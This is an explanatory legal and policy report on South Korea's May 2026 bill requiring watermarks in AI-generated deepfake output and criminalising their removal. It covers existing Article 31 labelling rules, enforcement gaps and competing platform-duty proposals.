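# South Korea's May 2026 bill to require AI watermarks and punish their removal

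## What Korean law already requires of AI-generated content

In May 2026, Kim Dai-sik and nine other National Assembly members from the opposition People Power Party proposed an amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The bill would require businesses that offer AI to put a mark of AI origin in the image, video or audio file itself, and would make damaging, forging or altering that mark a crime. South Korea already had labelling rules, which had been in force for four months, but the government had put off enforcing them.

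The act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. English accounts call it either the "Framework Act" or the "Basic Act", two translations of the same Korean word. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (2026), only Article 31, on transparency, deals with labelling. The others cover subjects such as start-up support, data centres, training data and ethics committees. The details of Article 31 are in two lower-ranking texts, Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree (the government's detailed rules under the act) and a set of transparency guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, the ministry in charge.

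### Labels, watermarks and metadata

A label is any notice that AI made a piece of content. One example is the line in a chatbot's window saying that AI wrote the answers. If someone copies an answer into an email, the label is not copied with it.

A watermark goes into the content itself. A visible watermark is like a television channel's logo in the corner of the picture, and the audible equivalent is a spoken announcement in a recording. A hidden watermark is a change to the pixels or the sound wave that is too faint for people to notice, but that software can detect if it is programmed to look for the pattern. For example, a song from an AI music generator can carry a hidden watermark and still sound normal.

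Metadata is information that a file stores alongside the picture or sound. Phones record the date, and often the place, in every photo they take, and a file can store a signed record of how an AI tool made an image in the same way. BSA's *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요*, a Korean-language explainer from a software industry association, lists watermarks and secure metadata among the existing tools for finding out who made an image and whether anyone altered it. Watermarks and metadata differ in how well they survive copying and editing, but the Korean rules classify marks by whether a person or a machine can read them. Hidden watermarks and metadata both count as machine-readable.

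### Who has to label

The duties in Article 31 fall on operators, which are businesses that develop and provide AI or offer products or services built on another developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), a newsletter from a Seoul law firm, gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service, as an example of a business that builds on another developer's AI.

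Someone who only uses such a product counts as a user and has no obligations under Article 31. In the firm's example, a YouTuber makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI has to label the videos, but the YouTuber does not, even though the YouTuber is the one who publishes them.

Size and professional status make no difference to this. Shin & Kim discuss an example from another of the ministry's guidelines, a film that uses AI to make an actor look younger. The company that develops the de-ageing technology and the company that adapts it into a service for film-makers are both operators. The studio that buys the service and makes the film is a user, so it has no labelling duty. Neither do the streaming platform that shows the film and its subscribers. The firm adds that a company's status depends on its actual role and business structure, and that each case needs its own assessment.

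A company can also be a user in one part of its business and an operator in another. At an industry seminar in August 2026, Jeong Ho-seon, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, said that a game studio may well count as only a user if it uses a commercial AI tool in-house to draw concept art or write quest text (문, 2026, *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*). Jeong said that if the studio builds generative AI into the game to generate a character's lines during play, it becomes an operator and Article 31 applies.

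The same rules apply to foreign companies when their actions abroad affect the Korean market or people in Korea. A foreign operator with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or a daily average of one million Korean users over the last three months of that year. It isn't clear how much this helps with labelling. The representative's tasks listed in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) all concern safety measures for very large models or "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, such as those that screen job applicants. The American law firm Cooley describes the role more broadly, as answering government inquiries.

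### Article 31 and its decree

Article 31 has three main paragraphs, and they concern different things: the service, its output, and output that people could mistake for reality.

Paragraph (1) requires operators whose products run on generative or high-impact AI to tell users so beforehand. Cooley summarizes the definition of generative AI as AI that mimics the structure and features of its input data to produce text, images, sound or video. The notice can appear in the terms of service, on the screen or, for an offline service, on a sign at the premises, and the paragraph sets no requirements for the content itself.

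Paragraph (2) requires an operator that provides generative AI to indicate that the output came from generative AI. Article 23(2) of the decree allows the operator to use either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable one. If the operator uses a machine-readable mark, it must also give a notice at least once, in text or by voice.

Paragraph (3) is stricter and covers what Korean lawyers call deepfake output, meaning artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. This is wider than the everyday English sense, which is usually a forgery of a real person, because it depends only on realism. A convincing AI photograph of a flood that never happened would seem to qualify even with nobody in it. Image and video generators now routinely produce such material, so much ordinary use probably falls under the stricter rule, though text never does. The operator must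 disclose the AI origin in a way that users can clearly recognise, and Article 23(3) of the decree requires the operator to consider its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances.

If deepfake output is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the operator may give the notice in a way that does not interfere with showing or enjoying the work. According to Shin & Kim, a logo or similar mark must normally stay on screen for as long as AI-made video footage plays. For an artistic work, they say, the operator can instead show the notice at a different time from the main content or use a mark that viewers don't see.

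The relief is less useful to film-makers than it looks. A studio that makes a film with somebody else's AI service is a user, so it had no duty to begin with. The service's operator does have a duty, but when a customer downloads a clip, the operator often can't know whether it will end up in a short film or a fake news report.

The artistic exception is in Article 31(3) itself, so ministry guidance cannot remove it. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* confused this point in January 2026 by reporting that deepfakes need clear, human-recognisable labelling "without exception". The phrase makes sense as a description of the general rule that operators can't use a hidden mark in place of a perceptible one.

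According to Shin & Kim, all or part of Article 31's notice and labelling duties do not apply when the use of AI is already apparent from the product's name, the text on the screen, the outside of the device or the output itself. The same is true when an operator uses the AI only for its own internal business.

### On the screen and in the file

Companies told the ministry that the act and the decree were hard to apply without guidance, and the ministry organized its guidelines around existing types of service. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, a tracker of digital regulation, the ministry released the guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the act took effect, and revised them five days later.

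The guidelines set labeling requirements according to where the output is. While it remains inside the service, a label on the service's own screen is enough. A chatbot can open with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window. A service with no room for text can use a tooltip that appears under the cursor. A voice assistant can announce itself once before first use instead of at every answer, and a talking appliance can carry the notice on its casing. A game operator can identify an AI character in its name or first line of dialogue, and mention AI voices when the player logs in. A document-writing tool needs a logo in its interface and a notice before use, but it doesn't need to label each document while the work stays in the tool.

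If users can download AI-generated output or share it outside the service, an on-screen label is not enough, and the file itself must carry a mark. The kind of mark depends on the file type and on whether the output is realistic enough to count as a deepfake. The methods below come from Shin & Kim's summary.

| Exported output | Mark that people can perceive | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
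| Text | Document header; for code, a comment or the project description | File metadata |
| Image | Logo in the picture | Hidden watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Hidden watermark or metadata |
| Deepfake video | Logo or similar mark for the whole of the AI-made footage | Not sufficient, except for artistic works |
| Audio | Short spoken notice at the start | Hidden audio watermark or metadata |
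| Slides and other files | Header, or part of the first slide | Author field or other metadata |

An operator that chooses the machine-readable option must tell users at least once, when they download the file, that AI made it.

When an image generator produces a cartoon dog, a logo in the app's interface meets the operator's duty under Article 31. If the user downloads the picture, the operator has to mark the file, but it may use a hidden watermark together with a single line of text on the download page. Only the user is certain to see that text. Anyone who comes across the picture later, on a social network or in a group chat, sees no label unless software reads the watermark for them. For a photorealistic image of a cabinet minister taking an envelope of cash, the operator has to put a visible label in the picture itself. But if the user crops the label off and posts the picture, neither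 act breaches Article 31, because the duty falls on the operator.

The guidelines are least strict for audio. They require only a short spoken notice at the start, which does not have to be repeated during playback. The summary lists a separate, stricter rule for deepfake video but none for realistic voices, so a cloned voice may need only the same opening notice.

The guidelines set out the ministry's interpretation of Article 31 and are not binding. An operator that ignores them breaks the law only if it also violates the act or the decree, though in most cases it would do both. The guidelines go further than the act and the decree on at least one point. Article 23(3) of the decree lets an operator disclose deepfake output in a way that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or with software, but the guidelines rule out machine-readable marks for such output. An operator that relied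 on a hidden mark and gave users a simple tool to read it would go against the guidelines but could argue that it complied with the decree. That argument might fail, because the act also requires that users be able to recognise clearly that the output is AI-generated.

The distinction between the screen and the file also comes from the guidelines. According to Shin & Kim, neither Article 31 nor the decree separates output inside a service from output that leaves it. The Kim bill's requirement for a mark in the file would therefore largely give the force of statute to something the ministry already expects of operators.

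### Orders, fines and the grace period

The heaviest penalty for breaking these rules is an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars, by Cooley's conversion), which an authority can impose without a criminal conviction. The fine applies only indirectly to a missing watermark, though news reports tend to present it as the direct penalty.

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach and, if it confirms one, order the operator to stop or correct it. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a legal guide to the act, names three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to give notice that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to comply with an order. Cooley adds refusing a government inspection. Neither lists a missing label as a ground for a fine. Shin & Kim likewise describe an administrative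 fine for breaches of the advance-notice duty and a corrective order for breaches of the labelling duty, which in their summary includes the rule on deepfakes.

The result is somewhat backwards, because the less serious failure can be punished sooner. An operator can be fined immediately for leaving out of its terms of service that its product uses AI. If its video generator exports realistic fake news footage with no mark, the operator first receives an order to fix the problem and is fined only if it ignores the order. One defence is that labelling is technically harder than writing a notice and that firms deserve a chance to correct mistakes, but this approach means the operator isn't fined for the first unmarked clips.

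The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list shows a separate article on penalties, Article 42, before the one on administrative fines. None of these legal summaries links Article 42 to labelling or mentions a criminal penalty for breaching Article 31. At the same August seminar, the head of Hwawoo's games practice called the act an administrative transparency regulation meant to secure safety and users' right to know. He contrasted it with the policing rules in Korea's games law on disclosing the odds of random-reward items. His description of the current act is fair, and the Kim bill's criminal provision would be a large change from it.

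Under the act, the ministry can penalise only operators. According to a footnote in the Korean original of the law firm Shin & Kim's newsletter, *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), there is no legal basis for directly penalising a user who removes an operator's watermark while the content is circulating. The footnote also mentions a separate bill that would impose a labelling duty on people who post, under the Network Act, which governs online platforms and what people publish on them.

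Even operators face little risk for now. The labelling duties have applied since January, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from the day the act took effect, so it cannot end before late January 2027. During the grace period, the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, describes exceptions for cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The ministry has called watermarks "a minimum safety measure to prevent the misuse of deepfakes", Asia Business Daily reported, and said it would use the period to refine the guidelines with industry. When Kim and the other sponsors proposed criminal penalties in May, nobody could yet say whether the existing fines worked, because the ministry had not begun normal enforcement.

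The ministry set up a help desk for the act, run by Korea's software industry association, and by late September 2026 it had received 461 online queries. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 212 of these were about the transparency duty and that firms remained confused about labelling eight months after the act took effect.

The rules are unclear on screenshots and clips, for example. If a game contains AI-made scenery and lets players save or share clips, the guidelines on exported files seem to call for a mark in every clip. Jeong, the Hwawoo lawyer, told the August seminar that this would be excessive. Jeong said that a game blends so many assets in real time that marking them all perfectly is nearly impossible technically, and that screenshots and recordings merely document play. In Jeong's view, a studio has enough of a legal defence if it puts a general notice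 on the loading screen or in the terms and keeps internal logs of where it used AI. But Jeong advises the industry, and the ministry may disagree. If it does, a studio will probably find out through a corrective order after the grace period ends.

Article 31 may have changed by then. Lawmakers filed nine further amendments to the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), and two of them would rewrite the labelling duty.

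## The May 2026 bill and its sponsors' case

Kim Dai-sik and nine other lawmakers introduced the bill on 11 May 2026. Ten is the minimum number of members needed to introduce a bill in the National Assembly. *Korean bill seeks strict watermark mandate on AI-generated content* (Jung, 2026), a Korea Times article published on 17 May, describes the sponsors' party, the People Power Party, as the main opposition. The news site Digital Today wrongly calls it the ruling party, which makes the bill look more likely to pass than it is.

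The fullest description of the bill is in Shin & Kim's (2026) weekly bulletin on new legislation. The bulletin summarizes the sponsors' reasons and lists the articles that would change, but doesn't reproduce the clauses or give a bill number. Several points that would matter in court depend on exact wording that the bulletin only paraphrases.

### A mark in the file and a ban on removing it

Article 31(3) doesn't specify where an operator must disclose the AI origin of deepfake output. The Kim bill would require the operator to insert a hidden or visible watermark of "codes, letters or symbols" into the output itself, so a caption beside the video player would no longer be enough.

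The bill would also prohibit anyone from damaging, forging or altering the required mark. Shin & Kim's summary doesn't define those verbs. On an ordinary reading, someone who crops or blurs a logo damages it, and someone who edits a hidden code so that it names a different generator alters it. Forging would mean making a false mark. A politician's aide, for example, might stamp an AI logo on a genuine recording so that the public dismisses it as fake. Most discussion of the bill is about removal, but false marks on real footage could do as much harm.

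The maximum penalty for breaking the ban would be two years in prison or a criminal fine of 20 million won, about 13,500 US dollars by Jung's conversion. According to Inven Global's *Korea Game Industry Association Opposes Mandatory AI Disclosure in Game Industry Act*, a games bill led by another People Power lawmaker, Kim Seong-won, sets the same maximum penalties for damaging or altering AI notices.

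According to Shin & Kim's summary, the criminal penalty applies to tampering. The summary lists no new penalty for an operator that never adds a mark, so the ministry would presumably still have to order a correction before it could fine the operator. If so, a company could release thousands of unmarked videos and receive only a correction order, while prosecutors could charge a person for cropping the logo from one marked video.

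### Hidden marks, text and intent

An operator could probably comply with a hidden mark alone. In Shin & Kim's summary, the bill allows an "invisible or visible" watermark with no further condition. But Digital Today reports that users must be able to identify the mark clearly, a requirement similar to the current wording of Article 31(3). If that wording stays, an operator using a hidden mark might also have to give users a way to read it, such as a free detection tool. The enforcement decree already allows disclosure that people can check with software.

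The ministry's guidelines rule out hidden marks for most deepfake output. If the bill lets operators choose a hidden mark, it would be looser than the guidelines on the material that most worries its sponsors. Neither Shin & Kim nor Jung mentions any duty on platforms to run software that reads hidden marks for viewers.

The bill almost certainly doesn't cover text. The word "letters" in the bill refers to part of the mark, and the summary describes the content to be marked as "sound, images or video, etc." The "etc." leaves a little doubt, but Article 31(3) doesn't cover text now and the sponsors don't mention text in their reasons.

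The bill probably leaves out unrealistic pictures as well. The summary uses the language of Article 31(3) for the current duty, and Jung describes it as a rule for highly realistic content. An AI cartoon would then stay under the looser rule in Article 31(2). Cropping the logo off the cartoon would probably not be a crime, because the ban covers the marks required for deepfake output.

Neither account of the bill gives a standard for how much editing a watermark must survive. Jung says the aim is to keep information about AI origin attached to a file while people edit, download and repost it. But a small logo in the corner of a video, which anyone can crop off, would seem to satisfy the bill because it is a visible watermark in the output itself. Digital Today reports that California, by contrast, requires permanent labels and free tools for detecting them. The Kim bill seems to rely on the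 threat of punishment to stop people from removing weak marks.

Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, Korea does not punish people who were unaware of the facts that make their act a crime, unless a statute provides otherwise. Someone who trimmed a video without noticing a hidden watermark would therefore have a good defence, but someone who saw the logo and cropped it out would not, even if they did so only to fit a wide video onto a phone screen. To protect the second person, the bill would need a further condition, such as an intention to deceive. Neither Shin & Kim nor Jung mentions such a condition, though the clause itself might contain one.

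It's also unclear how the bill would treat artistic works. If the amended Article 31(3) keeps its relief for them, that relief would still apply to the operator's choice of mark and wouldn't necessarily excuse a film editor who removes the mark from a clip. Under the present law, the editor is a user and can remove the mark freely.

### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, the Kim bill has not become law, and there is no public report of a committee vote on it. Shin & Kim list it under the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. Kim, the lead sponsor, sat on the Education Committee when the bill came out, according to Digital Today, and so was not among the members who would examine it first.

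Some amendments to the AI Basic Act have taken effect since the Kim bill came out, but they deal with other subjects. *AI기본법 시행 반년* (Edaily, 2026) reports that amendments in force from 21 July cover public bodies' purchases of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (홍, 2026) reports that speakers at a Seoul policy forum in November were still discussing a law that puts the labelling duty on operators alone.

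By 7 August the committee had also received seven of the nine amendments to the act that lawmakers filed over the summer. The other two were still open for public comment. An Assembly official told 안 that discussion would continue during the committee's review, with input from industry and users. Korean committees often merge several bills on the same law into one text, so parts of the Kim bill could pass without the rest. For instance, its tampering ban could be combined with a narrower labelling duty from another bill.

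This bill is easy to confuse with another amendment to the same act, which Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a day later, on 12 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending local operations requirement in AI Basic Act* lists that bill as an amendment to Articles 36 and 43. According to Shin & Kim, it would require foreign operators to report a change of domestic representative and to make sure that the ministry can always reach the representative. It does not deal with watermarks, though Cho has also proposed a watermark bill under the Network Act.

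The Kim bill's start date is also unknown. Korean bills normally set it in supplementary provisions at the end, but neither Shin & Kim nor Jung gives the date. Millions of unmarked copies could already be online by the time the tampering offence took effect, and the offence could not apply to anything people did before then, because the constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

### Why the sponsors want it

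The sponsors' case begins with what happens after content leaves the service that made it. Someone who generates a video with AI already knows it is artificial, so the caption in the app adds little. The people the video might fool usually see it elsewhere, in a group chat or on a social network, without the caption.

According to Shin & Kim's summary, the sponsors are concerned that the current law doesn't specify what the operator must label. Once people process the output and pass it on, viewers may never learn that AI made it, and may take it for human work or a record of something real. Jung writes that most services satisfy the rule with a small caption or icon in their own interface, and that the label often disappears when other people take a screenshot, crop the picture or repackage it. For example, a screenshot of a picture doesn't include a notice that was on the download page.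 Jung gives no count of the services that label their output this way.

When someone removes a label, the operator may have done everything the law requires, and the person who removed it has no duty to keep it. Jung writes that the law doesn't clearly treat such people as violators, a more cautious claim than Shin & Kim made in February. The sponsors call this gap a "blind spot".

The bill's watermark requirement and its ban on removal depend on each other. A watermark in the file is more useful than a caption on a screen because it can travel with the content. But if anyone may legally remove it, it mostly affects people who never meant to mislead anyone. Operators have little control over a file once it has been downloaded. A ban on tampering would at least let the authorities act against people who remove the mark on purpose, who are likely to be the ones trying to pass the video off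 as real.

People outside the sponsors' party have described the same gap. In January, two days before the act took effect, Cho criticised it for leaving the distribution stage unprotected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Must Prevent the Flood of Deepfakes Fueled by AI*. 정 (2026), in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper published by the industry group Startup Alliance, reports that companies were asking whether labels can last once content circulates and who is responsible for them. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that lawmakers still had to address the lack of any sanction for users who delete deepfake watermarks. Although they don't agree on the remedy, their accounts make it hard to dismiss the gap as an opposition talking point.

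The sponsors' account of operators' existing duties is less convincing, because the guidelines already call for a mark in exported files. The sponsors could fairly reply that the guidelines aren't binding. But they introduced the bill during the grace period, so they couldn't know how many operators would have followed the guidelines once fines were possible.

### The crime figures

Digital Today's report on the Kim bill and Cho's Network Act bill includes statistics that show why lawmakers feel pressure to act on deepfakes. The reasons given in Shin & Kim's summary include no statistics.

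The police's National Office of Investigation counted 1,827 deepfake sex crimes between November 2024 and October 2025, and officers arrested 1,438 people. Detected cases rose by 50.1 percent from the previous twelve months, and arrests rose by 47.8 percent, from roughly 970. The Korea Communications Standards Commission told Cho's office that it reviewed 1,913 deepfake sex crime videos in 2021 and 23,107 in 2024, about twelve times as many.

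None of these figures counts removed labels. The police figures end almost three months before the AI Basic Act took effect, and the commission's stop at 2024. Operators had no duty to label anything under Article 31 at the time, so these cases can't show how often people remove the labels the act requires.

They also concern a crime that labelling does little to prevent. If someone makes a sexual video of a classmate, the classmate suffers whether or not the video carries an AI logo, and many viewers may know that it is fake. The 1,438 arrests show that police could already act against such crimes without a watermark law. Lawmakers are also extending sex-crime law separately. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) describes a bill on explicit AI material that shows no real person.

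The totals might rise for reasons other than more offending, such as more victims coming forward or police spending more time on these cases. The twelvefold increase in reviewed videos is large enough that deepfake abuse has very probably grown. But the number of reviews measures the commission's workload, and several reviews may be of copies of the same video.

The removal tutorials are more relevant. Digital Today reports that guides to removing watermarks are spreading on YouTube and social media, and that some use only the editing tools built into Windows and Mac computers. This helps the sponsors' case because it suggests that people can remove a visible mark without special skill. But it doesn't show how many people follow the guides, or how many of them do so to deceive others rather than for something harmless, such as a school presentation.

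Better evidence for the bill would come from a sample of misleading AI videos already in circulation. Investigators would check how many of the videos an AI service had watermarked, and how many of those watermarks someone had removed. Without these numbers, nobody can tell how much of the problem the tampering ban would reach. A person who makes a fake with a tool that adds no watermark wouldn't break the ban, because there is no watermark to remove.

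### One cropped video under both sets of rules

The Kim bill would move the duty to mark exported files from guidance into statute, which would settle the argument over whether an operator can ignore the guidelines and still comply with the law. The government could probably get much of the same result by amending the enforcement decree, which needs no vote in the Assembly. The tampering offence does need a vote, because a new crime must be based on a statute.

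Suppose a company's app makes a realistic video of a fire at a Seoul shopping centre. A user downloads it with the company's logo in the picture and sends it to a friend. The friend crops out the logo and posts the copy on a video platform, where thousands of people take it for news footage.

| Step | Rules in force | Under the Kim bill |
|---|---|---|
| The app shows the video to the user | The operator must disclose the AI origin; under the guidelines, a label on the app's screen is enough | The operator must put a watermark in the video itself |
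| The user downloads the video | The guidelines call for a logo throughout the footage; the user has no duty | The statute requires a watermark, possibly a hidden one; the user has no duty |
| The friend crops out the logo | No breach of the AI Basic Act | A crime under the tampering ban |
| The friend posts the copy | No breach of the AI Basic Act | No separate offence |
| The platform hosts the copy | No labelling duty under the AI Basic Act | No new duty |

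The company isn't liable under either set of rules if it marked the file properly. If it didn't, it faces a corrective order first, at least once normal enforcement begins. Other laws could still apply to the friend under either set. For example, posting the video as part of a fraud would be a crime with or without the logo.

In the first row, the bill goes further than the guidelines, because Shin & Kim's summary doesn't distinguish between output shown inside a service and exported files. A service that doesn't allow downloads might still have to watermark its realistic videos. The watermark would have some practical value, since people can record their screens, but it would add work for services that currently rely on an on-screen notice.

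The case would be less clear if the friend had taken a screenshot instead of cropping the file. A screenshot that leaves out the logo is an unmarked copy, but the original video and its watermark are unchanged. A prosecutor could argue that making an unmarked copy damages the mark, and the defence could answer that nobody touched it. Jung names both screenshots and crops as ways that labels disappear, so it would be odd if the offence covered only one of them, but the verbs in the summary don't make clear whether it covers screenshots.

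The gap is larger for the friend's followers. The summary lists damaging, forging and altering the watermark as prohibited acts, but not distributing an unmarked copy. Somebody who knows the fire video is fake and reposts the cropped version to a million people would apparently commit no offence under the bill, even though the person who cropped it might have shown it to only a handful.

The platform has no duty to detect the missing mark, restore it or take the video down. But if its software wiped a hidden watermark while compressing an upload, a ban that applies to "anyone" could in theory apply to the platform company. Prosecutors would have a weak case over ordinary compression if the company didn't know about the particular watermark, but a company that knew its system destroyed marks and kept using it would be at greater risk. A separate bill of 18 June 2026, listed in Digital Policy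 Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels*, addresses the problem through the law on platforms.

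## The case for binding platforms and people who post

Several Korean lawyers, academics and lawmakers want labelling duties to apply to the people who post AI content and the platforms that show it, because those people and platforms still have some control over a file when the operator no longer does. Most of their proposals would amend the Network Act rather than the AI Basic Act.

### Who has to keep the mark

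Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob suggested to Digital Today creating a legal category, "distributor", for companies such as YouTube that carry AI content without making it. Lee also suggested adding AI-generated content to the user-protection rules of the committee that reviews broadcasts and online material. China already regulates both the creation and distribution of AI content and makes platforms responsible for managing it, according to the same article.

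Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, made a related argument at a policy forum on 16 November 2026. Park said the law must state clearly what each business is responsible for, because one has to apply the mark and another, such as a social network or streaming service, is in a position to keep it. At present, neither is responsible if the mark disappears between the download and the viewer's screen.

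홍 reports that Park wants a separate law for this duty rather than an amendment to the AI Basic Act. That makes some sense, because a platform can spread a fake video without using any AI itself. "Separate law" could mean a new statute or a change to the Network Act, and the government's current policy on AI bills would affect the two differently.

Duties on posters and platforms would cover cases that the Kim bill misses. In the example of the fake shopping-centre fire video, a friend crops out the logo before posting it. If posters had to declare AI content, the friend would have to declare the video no matter who had cropped it. So would someone who made a similar video at home with a free model that adds no watermark.

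A platform's duty to preserve marks would help less in the fire example, because the logo has already been cropped out when the file arrives. The platform could help only if the file also carried a hidden watermark that survived the crop. The duty matters more when a user uploads a properly marked file and the platform's own processing strips the metadata or damages the watermark.

A duty to declare AI-made videos would make it easier to pursue people who post them to deceive, even though those people won't comply with it. The authorities would have to show only that AI made the video and that the poster knew this and didn't say so. They wouldn't need to find out who removed the watermark, or whether there had ever been one. Proving that the poster knew could still be hard when they had only shared a clip from a group chat.

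### The proposals since 2024

Lawmakers proposed platform duties well before the AI Basic Act took effect. In 2024 Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party, then the ruling party, introduced a Network Act amendment that the media regulator at the time supported. According to Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'*, platforms above a certain size would have to label AI-made text, sound, images and video as "virtual information", and those that set up no labelling method would face a fine. The 2024 bill covered text, unlike Article 31(3) and probably the Kim bill.

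The 2024 bill would also require platforms to try to stop unlabelled AI content from spreading, by deleting it or blocking access. They would have to warn users who broke the rules or restrict their earnings. Nobody could remove a label without a justifiable reason, and an enforcement decree would list content that needed no label. In practice, a user who uploaded a picture to a Naver blog or a KakaoTalk chat would be asked whether AI had made it, and other people would then see a label.

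The government returned to the idea on 10 December 2025, this time because of advertisements in which AI-generated doctors and other invented experts promoted food and medicines. Its plan would require people who post AI-made photos or videos to label them as such, probably by ticking a box at upload, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads... Introducing 'AI-Generated Content Labeling System'*. Platforms would have to tell posters about this duty and how to comply. Users would not be allowed to remove or damage the label.

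The plan demanded less of platforms on labelling than Kim Jang-gyeom's bill, because it asked them to inform people, not to search for unlabelled content. It was much stricter about false advertising. A platform that ignored a request to correct such material would first receive a corrective order and, if it still refused, face criminal sanctions. The government also wanted to review suspect food, medicine and cosmetics advertisements within 24 hours.

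An official at the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the current media regulator, said the National Assembly would decide whether the labelling duty covered only advertisements or all AI-generated content. A duty limited to advertisements would cover the fake doctors but not the fire video, which is not an advertisement. Lawmakers from both main parties sponsored the bills behind the plan: Jeon Yonggi of the Democratic Party, and Kim Sanghoon and Park Junghoon of the People Power Party.

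In early 2026, Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party introduced the proposal closest to Park's argument. Cho's Network Act bill would ban damaging, forging or altering watermarks when distributing AI content. It would also require AI businesses and platforms above a certain size to support watermarks and take technical measures against tampering. The maximum penalty is an administrative fine of 10 million won, which is half the maximum criminal fine in the Kim bill, and there is no risk of prison. Cho sits on the Assembly committee that handles the AI Basic Act, which may help the bill get attention.

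Penalties vary across the bills, including two others from People Power lawmakers. Lee Sang-hwi's February 2026 amendment to the AI Basic Act would ban the same kinds of tampering as the Kim bill but punish them with an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, as 박영재 (2026) reports in *국민의힘 이상휘 의원, AI 생성물 표시 훼손·위변조 금지법 발의*. In March, Park Sung-hoon proposed administrative fines under the Network Act for failing to label AI output, together with new duties for foreign companies' local agents, according to 배 (2026) in *박성훈 의원, '엉터리 AI' 제동*.

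The bill of 18 June 2026 on preserving AI labels is the most recent Network Act proposal. Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation and classifies it as affecting platforms for user-generated content, AI developers and messaging services. Its subject is close to the duty Park called for five months later.

| Proposal | Who would have a duty | Main duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
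| Kim Jang-gyeom's Network Act bill, 2024 | Large platforms; anyone, for label removal | Label AI content; try to stop unlabelled content from spreading | Fine for a platform with no labelling method | Not law |
| Government plan, December 2025 | Posters, platforms and platform users | Declare AI content; inform posters; leave labels intact | No specific penalty announced for a missing label | Labelling part not law |
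| Cho's Network Act bill, early 2026 | AI businesses, large platforms and people distributing AI content | Support watermarks; prevent tampering | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won | Not law |
| Kim bill, May 2026 | Operators; anyone, for tampering | Put a watermark in deepfake output; leave it intact | Up to two years in prison or a criminal fine of 20 million won for tampering | Not law |
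| Network Act bill of 18 June 2026 | Platforms, AI developers and messaging services | Preserve AI labels | Unclear | Under deliberation |

### What has passed instead

None of these labelling proposals had become law by mid-November 2026, when Park still described platforms as having no clear duty to keep labels. The government had hoped to amend the Network Act in the first half of the year, but on 16 July President Lee Jae-myung was still calling for tighter rules on distribution as well as production. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports* (2026) reports the complaint behind this demand, that distributors who remove or tamper with labels escape regulation.

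A different amendment to the Network Act did take effect on 7 July, but it deals with illegal and "false or manipulated" information rather than AI labelling. Shin & Kim describe new self-regulatory duties for large platforms under it. The Assembly passed it on 24 December 2025 by 170 votes to 3, with many opposition members boycotting the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). Somebody who uses a convincing AI video to spread a lie may be liable under the amendment, but a harmless AI video wouldn't breach it merely because it lacked a label.

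Advertisers did get a disclosure rule on 1 June 2026. The fair trade regulator's endorsement guidelines now call for clear disclosure whenever an AI-generated "virtual person" promotes a product, as Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI Related Advertising* (2026) explains. The rule deals with much of the problem that prompted the December plan. It may also have made a general labelling duty seem less urgent, though none of the officials involved has said so.

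### Objections from platforms and free-speech critics

Platforms worry first about being blamed for what their users do. After the December announcement, an official of the Korea Internet Corporations Association said that platforms should not be responsible when users damage or alter a label. The association also wanted an exemption for creative content that people can easily recognise as AI-made. One reasonable reply is that a platform can control its own software even if it can't control its users. Cho's bill calls for technical measures, and a court could read this as a duty to make a proper effort. A platform that kept marks intact during compression might then comply even if some users cropped out logos before uploading.

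Cost is a fair concern, but the size thresholds in the 2024 bill and Cho's bill would spare small sites. When the regulator discussed labelling with Naver, Kakao, Google, Meta, X and TikTok in 2024, the companies asked for time to prepare, which is different from saying they could not do it. Meta was already putting "AI info" labels on some posts. The drawback of the thresholds is that people could move unlabelled fakes to smaller forums.

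False flags are a bigger problem for some of these duties than for others. Checking for a known watermark is a fairly narrow task, but stopping unlabelled AI content, as Kim Jang-gyeom's bill would require large platforms to attempt, means guessing which unmarked videos came from AI. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day, of which 50,000 are undeclared AI videos. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine ones would flag 45,000 AI videos and 19,000 real ones. About three in ten flags would be wrong, even though the detector seems fairly accurate. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem exists whenever most uploads are genuine.

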